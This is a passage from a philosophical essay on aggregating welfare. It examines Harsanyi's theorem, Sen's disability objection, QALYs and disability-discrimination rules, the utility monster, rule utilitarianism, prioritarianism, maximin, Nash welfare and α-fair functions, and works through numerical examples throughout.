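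It seems most reasonable to limit the unanimity premise. Ann and Ben want the bet only because they disagree about the weather, which Mongin calls *spurious unanimity*. Society can defer to people about what they value without deferring to them about facts. But if society respects unanimity only about outcomes, the premise no longer implies that utilities must be added. The limited premise requires society's score to rise when someone's utility rises and nobody else's falls, and multiplying positive utilities also meets this requirement.

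In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in which society has to follow unanimous preferences only when the plans depend solely on events to which everyone gives the same probability. Society's utility is then again a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Mongin and Pivato show with an abstract example that the compromise can still lead to a bad choice. In a concrete version, one of the town's three water pumps has failed, and the probabilities are 49% for pump 1, 2% for pump 2 and 49% for pump 3. Ann's test clears pump 3, so she is 96% sure that the fault is in pump 1. Ben's test clears pump 1, so he is 96% sure that it is in pump 3. Both give a plan to repair pumps 1 and 3 a 96% chance of success, and a plan to repair pump 2 a 4% chance. The compromise therefore tells society to repair pumps 1 and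 3, but the two tests together prove that the fault is in pump 2.

If Ann and Ben shared their results, they would have the same probabilities, and Harsanyi's theorem would apply again. It doesn't apply when people still disagree after sharing everything they know.

Unanimity can also mislead when a choice changes what people will want later. In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) point out that maximising the long-run total may mean choosing an option that everyone now likes less, because it leads to a better future.

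### A sum without probabilities

Harsanyi also endorsed an argument that the economist Marcus Fleming published in 1952. It doesn't use lotteries, so it avoids disagreements about probability. Its main premise, *separability*, is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which outcome is better doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing.

Suppose there are at least three people. We take a small gain for Ann as the unit and find a gain for Ben that is exactly as good. We then find a further gain for Ben that is also exactly as good as Ann's, and continue up his scale. Each of these gains is one step, and Ben's utility is the number of steps he has. With some technical assumptions, separability ensures that we can trade a step of Ben's for a step of anyone else's without making things better or worse, so the outcome with the most steps is best.

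We chose these steps to be equal in moral value, but they may not be equal in welfare. A prioritarian can build a scale in the same way, and each step on hers will require a larger gain in welfare as Ben becomes better off.

So if people share the same probabilities, anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises about lotteries should rank the town's policies by $u_{\text{Ann}}+k\,u_{\text{Ben}}$. The premises don't determine $k$, and they don't establish that the utilities measure how well Ann's and Ben's lives are going. But anyone who would rather multiply the utilities, or look only at the lower one, has to give up at least one of the premises.

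## What a sum of utilities permits

A sum of utilities doesn't depend on how utility is distributed between people, but maximising it often leads to equal shares of resources. Suppose we have 100 units of a resource to divide between two people, and each person's utility (here meaning well-being) is the square root of their share. Each unit then helps less than the one before. The first 25 units add 5 to a person's utility, and the next 25 add only about 2.1. An equal split gives each person 7.07, or 14.14 in total. A split of 80 and 20 gives them 8.94 and 4.47, or 13.42 in total.

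Economists call the utility of one more unit *marginal utility*. If marginal utility falls as people get more, total utility is largest when everyone's marginal utility is the same, because otherwise we could move a unit to somebody who would gain more from it. If everyone also has the same utility function, equal marginal utilities mean equal shares. The philosopher R. M. Hare, in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, adds that inequality tends to produce envy, hatred and malice, which lower total utility further. He concludes that utilitarians needn't worry about favouring extreme inequality in modern societies.

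The argument for equality weakens if redistribution shrinks the amount to be shared. Suppose one of the two people has 80 units and the other 20, and 40% of anything we transfer is lost, perhaps because people work less when taxes rise. We should stop after taking about 9 units, which leaves them with 70.8 and 25.5 and a total utility of 13.47. Continuing until their shares were equal would leave each with 42.5 and a total utility of 13.04, less than if we had done nothing.

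### When people gain unequally

The argument also depends on the assumption that people gain equally from resources. Suppose that A still gets a utility of √x from x units, but B has a disability that halves what she gets from any amount. The total is now

$$W(x)=\sqrt{x}+\tfrac12\sqrt{100-x}$$

and it is largest where the two marginal utilities are equal:

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}}=\frac{1}{4\sqrt{100-x}}$$

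This gives x = 4(100 − x), so A should get 80 units and B should get 20.

| Division | A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest total | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 2.24 | 11.18 |
| Equal resources | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 10.61 |
| Equal utilities | 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

With 50 units of resources each, B is worse off than A, yet maximising total utility takes 30 of B's units away. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) uses a similar case to argue that the equality utilitarians get from falling marginal utility is "egalitarianism by serendipity". That equality comes from the false assumption that people are alike.

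Maximising the sum works against B only when she is worse off than A and also gains less from the next unit. Sen doesn't claim that it always works against disabled people. If B's disability took 3 off her utility whatever her share, her marginal utility would be the same as A's at any given share, and the total would be largest at 50 and 50. That split wouldn't compensate her for the disability, but it wouldn't add to her loss. If she needed expensive equipment, she might gain more than A from each extra unit. With a utility of 2√y − 10 from y units, for example, an equal split would give her 4.14 and A 7.07, but the total would be largest if she got 80 units.

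A utilitarian could avoid Sen's conclusion by scaling utility to match moral importance. If we thought B had a stronger claim to help, we would assign a larger number to each of her gains, and the sum would then give her more. But we would have decided how much she should get before we added anything, so the sum would no longer be a reason for the decision. Sen's objection applies to utility as a description of how people's lives go, which is how utilitarians have traditionally understood it. Anyone who gives B's disadvantage any weight of its own is no longer only maximising the sum, so Sen doesn't need to show that it should always outweigh A's larger gains.

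Some other rules do better in this example. The maximin rule, for instance, would give B 80 units. John Rawls measures advantage by *primary goods* such as income, rights and opportunities, so B's disability would not change her share under his principle. Sen thinks this is too hard on her. He also thinks equalising utility can fail her. If B were naturally cheerful, or had learned to expect little, her utility might be as high as A's and she would get no extra help, though she still couldn't get up the stairs. He proposes looking instead at people's *basic capabilities*, such as whether they can move about.

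### Quality-adjusted life years

Health systems often compare treatments by the *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs) they produce. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in worse health has a weight of less than one. Suppose the hospital's single dose of medicine would give either Ann or Ben ten more years of life. Ann would live them in full health, and Ben would live them with a lasting disability that gives each year a weight of 0.7. Treating Ann would produce 10 QALYs and treating Ben would produce 7, so a hospital that maximised QALYs would treat Ann.

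A price limit can have the same effect without anyone choosing between two patients. Suppose an insurer pays up to $100,000 per QALY, and a drug that costs $80,000 adds one year of life. The drug costs $80,000 per QALY for patients otherwise in full health, so the insurer covers it. For patients with a weight of 0.7, it costs about $114,000 per QALY, so the insurer does not cover it.

The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, an American legal organisation, objects to this in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021). (ICER is an institute that assesses the value of drugs.) Among other things, it complains that the weights usually come from the general public. That is a serious problem of measurement, and we could address it by asking disabled people. But even if Ben agreed that his disability made his life worse, the hospital would still treat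 Ann, for much the same reason that A got 80 units.

QALYs put disabled patients at a disadvantage when a treatment extends life without improving it, but not in every decision. A treatment that removed Ben's disability for ten years would produce 3 QALYs, and Ann would have nothing comparable to gain. There is also a good reason to measure quality, because a measure that counted only years would rate two drugs equally if each gave Ann ten more years but one left her in constant pain.

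DREDF discusses an alternative measure, the "equal value of life years gained", which counts each added year the same whatever the patient's health. It treats Ann and Ben alike, but it can't distinguish between Ann's two drugs. DREDF argues that using QALYs breaks American discrimination law even when analysts also report this measure. It would be more defensible to use quality weights when comparing treatments for the same patient, but ignore them when deciding whose life to extend. This would mean giving up the sum of utilities, because a worse year for Ben would count as much as a better year for Ann.

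American law has moved some way towards this. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars a federally established research institute from using a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts life because of disability, as a threshold for cost-effectiveness (quoted in AAFA, 2023). In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services published a broader final rule, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024). It applies to organisations that receive federal money and covers methods of assessing value (National Health Law Program, *HHS Finalizes Rule to Strengthen Protections for People with Disabilities*). The department reasoned that such methods may discriminate when they place a lower value on extending disabled people's lives (Hertel Report, *HHS Rule Strengthening Protections Against Disability Discrimination*). It has since proposed an amendment,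 open for comment until 20 February 2026, that concerns gender identity, not the assessment of treatments (PolicyRisk, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities*, 2026).

### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. He objected that utilitarianism seems to require us all to be sacrificed to the monster. Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019) quotes the passage.

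The calculation is the same as for A and B. If person i gets a utility of $m_i\sqrt{x_i}$ from $x_i$ units, the total is largest when shares are proportional to $m_i^2$. A's multiplier was 1 and B's was ½, so A got four times as much as B. If a monster with a multiplier of 10 shares 100 units with nine people whose multiplier is 1, it should get about 92 units and each of the others less than one. If the monster's marginal utility didn't fall at all, it could end up with everything.

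Nozick's case is an objection to adding utilities. Somebody could judge options only by their consequences for well-being and still reject what Bailey (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, calls *distributive indifference*, the claim that a gain is equally valuable whoever gets it. He illustrates it with two people, Lucky and Unlucky. If we can give Lucky a large gain or Unlucky a small one, distributive indifference implies that we should help Lucky, although his life is already much better.

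Rescaling each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 would keep the utility monster from dominating the sum, but would also treat medicine for Ann and better biscuits for Ben as equally important. A utilitarian can instead keep the criterion and question our reaction to the case, arguing that no such being exists and that we can't really imagine one. We know what it is like to enjoy a meal more than somebody else does, but not what it would be like to have a life a million times as good as theirs.

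It may not always be available. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider digital minds with the monster's properties. They argue that most reasonable non-utilitarian views also face a version of the problem. Even if such minds never violated anyone's rights, they could have stronger moral claims than we do to state aid and scarce resources. Rules that favour the worst-off have a similar difficulty with people who are very hard to please. Sen's example is people who need to be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to reach an ordinary level of utility.

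### Sacrificing one person to save others

Most people think it would be wrong to murder one person to save five who are dying, even though total utility would be higher. In his half of Smart and Williams, Smart discusses a similar case from the philosopher H. J. McCloskey. A sheriff can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people, but only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

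These cases mainly attack the claim that only consequences matter. A utilitarian might answer by counting murder as a worse outcome than accidental death. If one murder were as bad as ten accidental deaths, it would be wrong to commit a murder to prevent five accidental deaths. Bailey points out that it would still be right to commit one murder to prevent two others. A utilitarian who gives this answer also gives up welfarism, because the extra badness doesn't correspond to any extra loss of well-being. To rule out murder in every case, we would need a *deontological* theory, on which some acts are forbidden whatever their consequences.

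#### Side effects

Utilitarians usually begin by pointing to side effects. Suppose that framing the man would save 300 people, a net gain of 299 lives, but that if the truth came out, the loss of trust in the law would do as much harm as 2,000 deaths. A 15% chance of exposure then carries an expected harm equal to 300 deaths, which is enough to make framing him wrong. This argument applies the criterion without changing it, and it probably gives the right answer for most real sheriffs.

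McCloskey can stipulate that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out. Smart accepts that a consistent utilitarian must then frame the man. He is unhappy with this conclusion, but also with the alternative of letting hundreds of people die painfully. He thinks we would be right to fear a man who could bring himself to do it, because such a man might also do terrible things for selfish reasons. A utilitarian could therefore prefer to live among people who would refuse to frame him.

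#### Rules and two levels of thinking

Hare developed this idea into a two-level theory. At the everyday level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as not killing and not lying. These are stronger than rules of thumb, because people brought up on them feel repugnance at breaking them. At the critical level, someone with plenty of time and full information would work out which act was best in each case. Hare imagines an archangel who can always think this way, and asks how it would bring up human children. It would teach them the everyday principles, for much the same reasons Smart gives for following habits and rules. It would also teach them to think critically when principles conflict, when a case is very unusual, or when choosing which principles to pass on.

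The two-level theory keeps the criterion but changes how people use it. It explains why a good sheriff would refuse to frame an innocent man, and why we should want him to refuse. But it doesn't show that refusing would be right, because Hare's archangel would frame the man if the facts were as McCloskey describes.

Harsanyi goes further. He holds that an act is right if it follows the set of rules that would maximise total utility, even if breaking a rule on this occasion would do more good. This is *rule utilitarianism*, and it changes the criterion for acts, although the sum still decides which rules are best. Like Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, we can write the two views as

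$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[W\mid a],\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[W\mid \pi]$$

where a is a single act and π is a policy for every situation. Card and Smith note that the formula for policies closely resembles the problem that a reinforcement learning agent has to solve.

Rules can help people coordinate. In Harsanyi's example, 1,000 utilitarians support an important measure and 800 people will vote against it. If the supporters judge each act separately, each will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, because only then would her vote decide the result, so nearly everyone stays at home and the measure fails. If they must all follow the same rule, they compare everybody voting with nobody voting, and they all vote.

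Smart calls it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. The philosopher David Lyons argued in 1965 that rule utilitarianism makes no difference to what we should do, because whenever breaking a rule would be best, we could improve the rule by adding an exception. Harsanyi's answer is that people would know about the exceptions. If a hospital had a rule that allowed doctors to kill one patient to save five, fewer people would go to hospital, so the rule would do harm even in years when nobody was killed. This is a good answer to Lyons, but only for rules that everyone knows. It also doesn't answer the sheriff example because, as McCloskey points out, an unjust system of punishment might do more good than a just one.

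Utilitarians, following Mill, say that we should keep strictly to the rules of justice because experience shows that doing so produces the most good. Rawls (1999) objects to this approach in *A Theory of Justice* because it makes the liberty of a few people safe only because violating it wouldn't usually produce more good. A utilitarian may think slavery is wrong because the slaves lose more than their owners gain. They surely do, but most people who object to slavery don't think they need to compare the losses and gains to know that it is wrong.

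#### Unrealistic cases

Hare thinks critics cheat when they use fantastic examples, because our moral feelings developed to deal with situations people actually meet and are poor evidence about a sheriff who knows he will never be caught. Smart thinks our reactions to particular cases may come from childhood conditioning, in which case we should use the general principle to correct them. He admits that his approval of the principle might also come from conditioning.

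This reply is partly right. When we imagine the sheriff, we may find it hard to believe that nobody will find out, even though that is part of the example. But the reply works only for unusual cases. Dividing resources between a disabled person and a healthy one is an ordinary problem, and so is choosing which drugs an insurer should cover.

### Small benefits to many people

The case of the mild headaches that together outweigh a life is one instance of a general result. If one person would lose H and each of n other people would gain b, the total rises whenever

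$$n>\frac{H}{b}$$

However large H is and however small b is, b multiplied by a large enough number of people exceeds H. Like the utility monster, this is an objection to adding up well-being across people, not to the claim that well-being matters.

Someone who dislikes this result might instead compare people one at a time and help whoever has the most at stake. That rule would require her to spare one person a severe pain rather than spare a million people a pain only 1% milder, which few people would accept. Anyone who lets numbers matter in this case needs a reason not to let them matter in others.

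Suppose one person is in pain of severity 100. It would surely be worse if two people each had a pain of 80, and worse again if four people each had a pain of 64. If we keep doubling the number of people and making the pain a fifth milder, then after 21 steps about two million people have a pain of just under 1, which is perhaps a slight headache. If each step makes things worse, and if a series of changes for the worse always leaves things worse than at the start, then two million slight headaches are worse than one person's agony.

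To avoid this conclusion, we have to reject at least one step and say that some pain is so bad that one person suffering it is worse than two people suffering a slightly milder one. This argument defends adding utilities better than the speed limit example does, because nobody in it accepts a risk for her own convenience. It doesn't prove that utilities add exactly, since anyone who thinks that each step makes things worse has to accept the conclusion, whatever formula she uses.

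### Pleasure in other people's suffering

If utility is felt happiness or satisfied preference, a sadist's utility counts as much as anyone else's. If a victim loses 100 units and each spectator gains 1 from watching, the total rises once there are more than 100 spectators. Rawls gives the more ordinary example of people who enjoy discriminating against others, and says that utilitarians must count this pleasure according to its intensity.

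Hare replies that the total will almost never favour the sadist. The victim usually suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find other pleasures or be cured, and letting them have their way has enormous side effects. These are all claims about how the sum would turn out, so they don't change the criterion. The victim's suffering is also less certain to outweigh the enjoyment of a large audience, such as the crowds that public executions used to draw. Hare would then have to rely on the side effects, which are probably bad enough, but many people would say that the crowd's enjoyment shouldn't count in favour of the execution at all.

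Harsanyi agrees with them, so he leaves hostile preferences, including envious ones, out of the sum. Utilitarianism, as he understands it, rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This exclusion changes the criterion. Sen points out that welfarism requires us to weigh pleasures only by their intensity, so we depart from it even if we merely give cruel pleasures less weight than other pleasures of the same intensity. Harsanyi could still add up the remaining utilities, but he would need a moral standard to decide which to exclude. He acknowledges that nobody has found a clear test for a legitimate interest.

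His exclusion of envious preferences also weakens one argument for equality. Hare counts envy among the harms of an unequal society, but if we leave envious preferences out of the sum, they can't be a reason to share wealth more equally. A utilitarian could still count the misery that envy causes and exclude only the wish to see others lose. That distinction is reasonable, but it would be hard to draw in a survey.

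Some preferences about other people aren't malicious. In an example from Sen and Williams, a man doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that a particular woman shouldn't read it, perhaps because he sincerely believes it would harm her. Sen and Williams think that what she reads is her own business, so a stronger preference on his part needn't carry more moral weight. But if she would gain 200 from reading it and 300 neighbours would each lose 1 from knowing that she had, her reading it would lower total utility by 100. The economist James Mirrlees, who defends utilitarianism, suggests ignoring some effects of this kind when people could simply decide not to be unhappy about them. This would often give sensible answers, but it again makes the sum depend on what people's utility is about.

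### The separateness of persons

Rawls thinks these problems have a common source. A woman who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more later, which is sensible because she is the one who benefits. According to Rawls, utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society, as if all its members were one person whose gains could make up for her losses. In the village, the clinic raises Ana's utility by 7 units and lowers Ben's and Cal's by 1 each. The total rises by 5, but neither Ben nor Cal gets any of Ana's gain. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

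This is incomplete as an account of why people are utilitarians. Rawls himself says that extending one person's choices to society is only the most natural way to arrive at the view. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem starts with separate people, each with their own preferences, and never treats them as one person. But Rawls can still object to the result, because Ben's loss goes uncompensated however we derive the sum.

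The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has a different reply. *Separateness of Persons*, which he co-wrote, describes a woman called Connie who can save only one of two people. She sees that the total will be the same either way and feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 note and two tens. Her mistake is to treat the two people as interchangeable. Chappell argues that utilitarians can instead value each person's well-being separately, and so feel torn between the two people while still thinking that neither choice is better.

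Seth Lazar, another philosopher, objects that Rawls's point was about what we ought to do, not how we should feel. Lazar says we shouldn't assume that a benefit to one person cancels an equal loss to another. Chappell (2018) agrees, but holds that the benefit can outweigh the loss without cancelling it, so an official who builds the clinic should still regret what Ben and Cal have lost. His view answers the charge that utilitarians treat people like money. But it doesn't change what the official does, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks Ben and Cal have a right to refuse.

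In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell also turns the objection against its proponents, arguing that only views that add harms up fully respect the separateness of persons. He argues that five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one, and that anyone who denies this gives the other four too little weight. This seems right when the harms are equally serious. But it doesn't follow that enough slight headaches can be as bad as a death by torture, because someone can count every person and still think that some harms are too serious for small ones to outweigh.

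Utilitarians can also reply that any rule that weighs people's interests must allow some people to lose so that others can gain. If we never allowed an uncompensated loss, we would be left with the Pareto criterion, and we couldn't recommend freeing slaves unless somebody paid their owners. Rawls's own principles would require some better-off people to accept less than they could have had. So the separateness of persons can't be a reason to reject every trade-off. But accepting some trade-offs doesn't commit us to all those that a sum permits. We could forbid killing innocent people altogether, for example, and still tax the rich to pay for hospitals.

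We could also add utilities but give more weight to people who are badly off. In the disability example, moving from an 80–20 split of resources to an equal one means that A loses 1.87 units of utility and B gains 1.30. This lowers the unweighted sum, but it counts as an improvement if each unit B gains has at least 1.45 times the weight of each unit A loses.

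## Rules that give more weight to the worse off

In the disability example, equal shares were better than the split with the largest total only if B's gains had more than about 1.44 times the weight of A's losses. *Prioritarians* have a general way to produce such weights. They put each person's utility (here meaning well-being) through a function g that rises more and more slowly, and add up the results:

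$$W=g(u_1)+g(u_2)+\dots+g(u_n)$$

If g is the square root, moving to equal shares takes 0.33 off A's score and adds 0.38 to B's. Each unit B gains counts about 1.7 times as much as each unit A loses, which is enough to make equal shares better.

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the view in a 1991 lecture. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), he compares it to falling marginal utility. Just as an extra pound usually does less for a richer person, an extra unit of well-being matters less, on this view, when it goes to someone who is already better off. B is one exception to the claim about pounds, which is empirical, but the claim about well-being still applies to B because it is a moral claim.

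Parfit starts from a case of Thomas Nagel's. A family can move to a city, where their disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where their healthy child would flourish. The healthy child has more to gain, so a utilitarian would choose the suburb. A prioritarian might choose the city, but would choose the suburb if the healthy child's gain were large enough.

The *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, is a simple test of whether a rule favours the worse off. Under this principle, transferring utility from one person to someone worse off is an improvement if none is lost and the amount is smaller than the gap between them. If utilities of 9 and 1 become 8 and 2, the sum stays at 10, so a utilitarian is indifferent. A rule that adds the square roots of the utilities counts the change as an improvement, because its total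 rises from 4 to 4.24. The alternatives to the sum differ mainly in how much utility they would allow to be lost in such a transfer.

### Maximin and leximin

Maximin would accept almost any loss. It scores an option by the lowest utility that anyone has:

$$W=\min(u_1,u_2,\dots,u_n)$$

The rule is appealing because the worst-off person has no stronger complaint than somebody would have under any other option, since every other option would leave somebody at least as badly off. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) notes that the rule can also be reached by strengthening the transfer principle until some transfer to a worse-off person is always an improvement, however much of it is lost on the way.

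Maximin ranks options only by the utility of the worst-off person. It ranks utilities of 1, 5 and 9 no higher than 1, 1 and 1, and a transfer that turns 1, 5 and 9 into 1, 6 and 8 does not affect the ranking. *Leximin* takes the others into account by comparing the second worst-off when two options tie for the worst-off person, then the third, and so on. But a tiny change in the worst-off person's utility can then reverse the ranking of two options, even if everyone else is far better off in one of them. Leximin ranks utilities of 1 and 100 above 1 and 2, but below 1.001 and 2.

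### Nash welfare

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, which gives the same ranking as the sum of their logarithms:

$$W=u_1\times u_2\times\dots\times u_n$$

Maximising the product of people's utilities counts equal percentage changes equally, so doubling one person's utility exactly makes up for halving another's. The mathematician John Nash used this product in 1950 to solve bargaining problems, measuring each person's utility as the gain over what they would get if the talks failed.

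In the disability example, the product is √x × ½√(100 − x). The ½ halves the score of every division, so it doesn't affect which is best, and the product is largest when both people get 50 units. For the same reason, the utility monster would get 10 of the 100 units, the same as each of the other nine people. But B gets no compensation for her disability, whereas maximin would give her 80 units.

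### Weights that depend on rank

The *generalised Gini function* sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each place in the order a fixed weight:

$$W=w_1u_{(1)}+w_2u_{(2)}+\dots+w_nu_{(n)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0$$

Here $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest utility. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) explain in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the score rises whenever anyone gains because every weight is positive, and that it respects the transfer principle because the weights fall.

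With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the score for two people equals half their total minus a sixth of the gap between them. The function therefore suits someone who cares about both the total and inequality. With three or more people, it can make a choice depend on the welfare of someone the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and a policy would raise Ann's welfare by 1 unit and lower Ben's by 1.75, leaving Ann worse off than Ben. If Cal is better off than both, the score changes by 3 × 1 − 2 × 1.75 = −0.5. If Cal is worse off than both, it changes by 2 × 1 − 1 × 1.75 = +0.25. This can't happen with a prioritarian sum, because each person's term depends only on that person's welfare.

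### From the sum to maximin

The *α-fair* family connects most of these rules. For positive utilities and α of at least 0,

$$W_\alpha=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_i\frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if }\alpha\neq1\\[2ex]\displaystyle\sum_i\ln u_i & \text{if }\alpha=1\end{cases}$$

At α = 0 the rule is the plain sum of utilities, and at α = 1 it is Nash welfare. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. Cousins describes the same family with the parameter p = 1 − α.

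A small gain to someone at utility u has a weight of $u^{-\alpha}$. A small gain to a person at 2 therefore counts for 4 times as much as the same gain to a person at 8 if α is 1, and 16 times as much if α is 2. With α = 1, taking a little utility from the person at 8 is worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of it reaches the person at 2.

Suppose the town can build only one of three things.

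| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Product | Lower utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theatre | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Pool | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Garden | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 21.16 | 4.6 |

The theatre has the highest total utility, the pool has the highest Nash welfare, and the garden is best under maximin. The pool also ranks first under the generalised Gini function with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

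### What each rule requires us to compare

All the scores in this table depend on Ann's and Ben's numbers being on the right scales. Rescaling only Ben's numbers can change the town's choice under other rules as well as the sum.

| Ben's utilities | Sum | Nash welfare | Maximin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the table | Theatre | Pool | Garden |
| Multiplied by 10 | Garden | Pool | Theatre |
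| Increased by 10 | Theatre | Theatre | Theatre |

Multiplying Ben's numbers by 10 makes his gains ten times as large, which reverses the sum's ranking. It also makes Ann the worse-off person under every option, so maximin now favours the theatre, which she prefers. Nash welfare still favours the pool because every product rises tenfold. Adding 10 to Ben's original numbers instead leaves the sum's ranking unchanged. But Ben's utility for the pool, 14.5, is then only about a third higher than his 11 for the theatre, while Ann's utility is 80% higher for the theatre than for the pool. Nash welfare therefore switches to the theatre.

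If we give up the sum, we therefore still need comparisons, but different ones. Besides comparisons of levels and differences, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *zero comparisons*, which are judgments about whether someone is above or below a meaningful zero. The last column of the next table shows how we can change the numbers without changing any ranking.

| Rule | What we must know | Changes that make no difference |
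| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | How one person's gains compare with another's | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same amount, adding a different amount to each person's |
| Maximin and leximin | Who is worse off than whom | Any increasing transformation, if it is the same for everyone |
| Nash welfare | Each person's zero, and how far above it they are in proportion | Multiplying each person's numbers by a different positive amount |
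| Generalised Gini | Both levels and differences | Multiplying by the same positive amount and adding the same amount for everyone |
| α-fair, with α above 0 but not 1 | Levels, differences and a common zero | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive amount |

A prioritarian with some other function g may need more information still, because just changing the common unit can alter her ranking. She also has to know how large a benefit is before she can give it extra weight. Parfit stipulates that each unit in his examples is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it. Without that stipulation, we couldn't tell a prioritarian who adds square roots of well-being from a utilitarian who measures well-being differently.

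Maximin compares only people's levels of welfare, but for anyone who accepts cardinal utility, this does not avoid Robbins's doubts about comparing gains. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows that if we can compare levels, we can also compare gains. Suppose Ann without a piano is exactly as well off as Ben without a boat, and Ann with a piano is exactly as well off as Ben with a boat. The piano then does as much for Ann as the boat does for Ben. Each person's own scale gives the relative sizes of their other gains, so we can compare those too.

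Nash welfare comes closest to avoiding comparisons, but it depends heavily on where we put zero. If we measured the village's utilities from the status quo, the clinic would give Ana +7 and Ben and Cal −1 each. The product is 7 × (−1) × (−1) = 7, as if the two losses cancelled out. The rule makes sense only if nobody can fall below zero. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe a family that allows negative utilities:

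$$W=-\sum_i e^{-\gamma u_i}$$

It approaches the sum as γ falls towards zero and maximin as γ grows. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility doesn't change its ranking, so the ranking doesn't depend on where we set zero. But γ has a definite meaning only once we have fixed the unit of utility.

### Harsanyi against maximin

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacks maximin both as a way to choose under uncertainty and as a way to treat people fairly. He imagines someone in New York who is offered a dull, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly to Chicago to take it. Because the plane might crash, under maximin she must take the dull job, however small the risk. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. People who used maximin behind the veil of ignorance would act as if they were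 almost certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi sees no justification for assigning that outcome so high a probability.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that maximin as a standard of fairness is "very different" from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and defends the standard without relying on the rule. This answers the Chicago example, because someone can give absolute priority to the worst-off member of society without using maximin to decide whether to board a plane.

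Harsanyi's other examples are about fairness. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one of them. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while B has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says Rawls's maximin principle would give the drug to B because B is less fortunate. That doesn't follow, because maximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is in each. If B gets the drug, A dies now and is the worst-off person, unless B's life would still be worse than A's even with the extra months. If A is the worst off, B's gain doesn't raise the minimum.

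His stronger example concerns education. Society can either teach higher mathematics to A, who is exceptionally gifted and longs to learn it, or train B, who has a severe intellectual disability and would get only minor satisfaction from the training. B is worse off either way, so maximin favours training B, even if any number of other people had to give up university as a result.

According to Harsanyi, Rawls defends such results by appealing to Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. Harsanyi replies that refusing B a resource to which B had no prior claim isn't using B. If it were, refusing A something far more important would more clearly be using A. I think Harsanyi is right about this. Rawls's better defence is that he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, where policies that help the most talented can often be made to help the poorest too.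 That makes the conflict rarer, but it leaves open what to do when it occurs.

The education example counts only against giving the worse off absolute priority. Suppose training B would raise B's utility from 1 to 1.01, and educating A would raise A's from 10 to 20. With α = 2, educating A adds 0.05 to the score and training B adds only about 0.01. A prioritarian can therefore favour the worse off strongly and still agree with Harsanyi that A should be educated.

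### Choosing a degree of priority

If priority isn't absolute, we need to decide how strong it should be. Parfit admits that we can't derive this from the view itself and have to use our judgement. A utilitarian might say this makes any choice of α arbitrary.

But α = 0 is also a choice, and it needs an argument such as Harsanyi's theorem. We can narrow the range of α by asking how much loss we would accept in a transfer. If we think it is right to take a little from the person at 8 when half of it reaches the person at 2, but wrong when only a tenth does, α must lie between 0.5 and about 1.7. Often we don't need to be even that precise. For example, the pool is better than both the theatre and the garden for every α from 0.14 to 30.

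The choice of zero is a more serious problem. If we add 10 to everyone's utility, the people at 2 and 8 move to 12 and 18, and with α = 1 a small gain to the worse-off person counts for only 1.5 times as much as the same gain to the better-off person, instead of 4 times. So nobody can defend a particular α without saying what a utility of zero means. Giving any degree of priority to the worse off can also require society to reject a gamble that everyone prefers, as in the example of the two coin tosses with unequal prizes.

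### Levelling down

Prioritarians often favour reducing inequality, but they don't think inequality is bad in itself. Parfit compares them to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. A prioritarian gives extra weight to helping someone because of how badly off she is, and would give it the same weight if nobody else were better off.

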